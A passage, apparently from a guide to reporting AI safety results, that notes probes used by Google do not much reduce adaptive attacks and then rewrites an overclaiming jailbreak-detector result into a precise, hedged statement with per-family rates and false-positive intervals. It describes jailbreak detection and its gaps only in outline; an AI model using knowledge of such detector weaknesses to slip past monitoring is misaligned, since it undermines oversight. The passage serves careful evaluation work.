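Kramár's group are similarly careful about Google's probes. They report that their findings helped with a successful deployment, but that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. A company's use of a detector is therefore not evidence for the most ambitious claim about it.

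### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose researchers test a detector on a model with 8 billion parameters and announce that it "blocks 95% of jailbreaks with 1% false positives". They used ten published attack families with 100 prompts in each, and the detector flagged 950 of the 1,000 prompts. It also flagged 5 of 500 harmless prompts. They could instead write:

> We trained the detector on one 8-billion-parameter chat model, running at 16-bit precision with its standard chat template and no system prompt. It flagged 950 of 1,000 prompts from ten published attack families, with detection rates of 96% to 100% in nine families and 68% in the tenth. We set the threshold on 1,000 harmless prompts from a public log. The detector then flagged 5 of 500 other harmless prompts from that log, or 1.0% (95% interval 0.3% to 2.3%). All prompts were short single messages in English. No attacker adapted to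 the detector, and we did not measure how many of the flagged prompts would have produced useful harmful answers.

This version uses "flagged" instead of "blocks" because the researchers measured the detector's scores, not the answers that reached an attacker. It also refers to ten published jailbreak families instead of "jailbreaks", and gives the 68% result that was hidden in the average.

The interval for false positives also helps a developer estimate how many false alarms to expect. In a service that receives a million similar harmless prompts a day, a rate between 0.3% and 2.3% would mean about 3,000 to 23,000 false alarms a day. The researchers can't give a comparable figure for a coding assistant or a service in another language, because none of their 500 prompts came from one.
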